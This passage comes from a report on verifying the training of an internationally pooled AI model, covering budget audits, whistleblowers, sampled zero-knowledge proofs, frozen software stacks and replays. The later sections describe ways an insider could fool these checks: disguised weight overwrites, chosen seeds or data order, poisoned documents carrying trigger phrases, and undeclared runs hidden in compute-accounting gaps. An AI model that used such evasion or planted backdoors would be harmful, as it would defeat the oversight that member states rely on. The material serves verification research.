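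Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources verifiable today, without new technology, because international institutions normally give their members enough information to see where the resources went. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as an example. Budgets and staff reports would show a member whether the laboratory spent its GPU-hours on the agreed model, but not whether an engineer had tampered with a few of the weights.

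People still help, because an insider works among colleagues who might report them. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as separate layers of verification that states could set up with little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Member states could also post their own engineers at the host site to run replays on spare machines. The files would never leave the site, but the engineers would need some way to be sure what the host's machines were running.

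### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. In principle, a laboratory could use one to prove that it trained the model as declared without showing anyone the weights or the data. Existing systems are far too slow for this. The fastest one that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe takes about 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. Existing systems also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs did.

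In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that would avoid both problems by checking small samples of the real calculation:

1. Before training, the laboratory publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer. A device on the network, ideally one that the auditor owns, hashes the data passing between servers.
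3. The auditor picks a step, one result within it, such as the output of a matrix multiplication, and some random positions in that result.
4. The laboratory reruns that part of the step and feeds the numbers to a public checking program. The program confirms that they fit the hashes and recalculates the chosen positions in BF16 and FP32.
5. The laboratory sends the auditor a proof that the program accepted everything. After compression it is about 200 KB.

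The laboratory produces all the hashes except those from the network device. Without that device, the laboratory could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened.

With 4,605 random positions, the check has only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the numbers, but it is much less likely to catch sparser errors. By the same formula, the auditor would catch an error in 0.01% of the numbers only 37% of the time, and a single wrong number among 4.2 million about once in 900 tries.

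The arithmetic also looks like a problem. The checking program adds the products one at a time and rounds to the nearest FP32 number. An H100's matrix units work differently, so an honest laboratory could fail the check. To avoid this, the program would have to contain a model of each chip, much like the emulators. The proposal lists support for different GPU designs among its open problems.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would slow training by 2% to 10%, mostly because the run has to be deterministic. They measured a 1.6% to 8.2% slowdown from determinism on a model of 7 billion weights with eight H100s, and projected the rest. Tensor parallelism would slow training more, because NCCL's deterministic settings reduce bandwidth there by 64% to 89%. They suggest writing a new kernel to avoid this.

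They think a deployable prototype could be ready in about 36 months, in mid-2029, two years after EFAI's expected start. Thirteen problems must be solved first. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a backward pass for a model with even a million weights, and they say a fundamental obstacle to such a proof would force them to rethink the protocol. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, training spread over several data centres, and traffic between GPUs inside a server. A laboratory choosing a method in 2027 could not rely on this design, but it could start publishing hashes immediately. That would cost little and would help an auditor under any of the other methods.

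### Freezing the software

Engineers who doubt that this is practical usually object to the software. Every component, from the compiler to the data pipeline, has to behave identically, and much of the code belongs to vendors who don't publish it. So the operator has to freeze the whole stack or retest it after every change for as long as the checks continue.

This is a strong argument against requiring replayable computing in every data centre in a country, where thousands of users run different programs. It is weaker for a joint laboratory, which has one operator and one large run at a time. Gensyn kept its computing replayable for a month, and the deterministic training software from DeepSeek and NVIDIA suggests that larger runs could be replayable too.

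A laboratory that freezes its software stack can still make some updates. A run that lasts months will probably need a security patch or a bug fix. The laboratory can install it at a checkpoint and declare that later steps used the new version. The auditor then replays each stretch with the software that produced it.

The objection is right about the burden on the auditor. To replay the run three years later, a member state has to keep copies of every library, driver and compiler version, and enough working GPUs that still work with them. A replay budget that covers only GPU-hours leaves this out. Reproducible arithmetic reduces what the state has to keep, because new kernels that follow the same rules should give the same bits.

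### What a perfect match leaves open

If the members replay every step and every hash agrees, they know that the declared recipe produced these weights, but not whether the recipe was harmless.

Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which a laboratory submits a "training" program that ignores the gradients and overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in what looks like training data. Each replay would match exactly, since the program does the same thing every time. They suggest that the auditor split the program into a forward pass with its loss, a backward pass and an update rule, run each part in isolation, and limit the update rule to a short formula based on the gradients. The auditor can also swap in its own backward pass, which should give the same gradients. The forward pass is then the main place left to hide anything, so the auditor can concentrate on reading it.

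An insider could also steer the result by choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. To prevent this, the members can fix the dataset first and then draw the random seed together, so that nobody can prepare a sequence in advance.

Poisoned documents are harder to deal with, because shuffling the dataset doesn't remove them. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing word frequencies with what is normal for that kind of text, tracing samples back to public sources, and having an AI model read the data. They warn that someone could have planted a message in a public source too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way for a laboratory to prove that an agreed classifier flags less than a set share of the data, but that only rules out what the classifier can recognise. A few documents with an odd trigger phrase would probably pass all of these checks.

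The replay still makes the search easier, because the members know exactly which data and code to search. They can keep both and search them again when detection tools improve. Baker and colleagues think the prospect of later searches might deter some cheating by itself.

A match also covers only the run that the laboratory declared. An insider could use spare time on the same cluster to train an undeclared version of the model. Verification researchers address this with compute accounting, which compares the total GPU-hours the declared work needed with what the cluster could have supplied. The comparison is imprecise. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ because the chips recalculated some results to save memory. A gap that size could hide a substantial amount of training.

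Finally, the members would need to confirm that the deployed weights are the ones they checked. Comparing the hash of the deployed file with the hash of the last checkpoint takes minutes, but the two will differ if the laboratory has fine-tuned the model since, as it almost certainly will have. The members would then need records of the fine-tuning as well.
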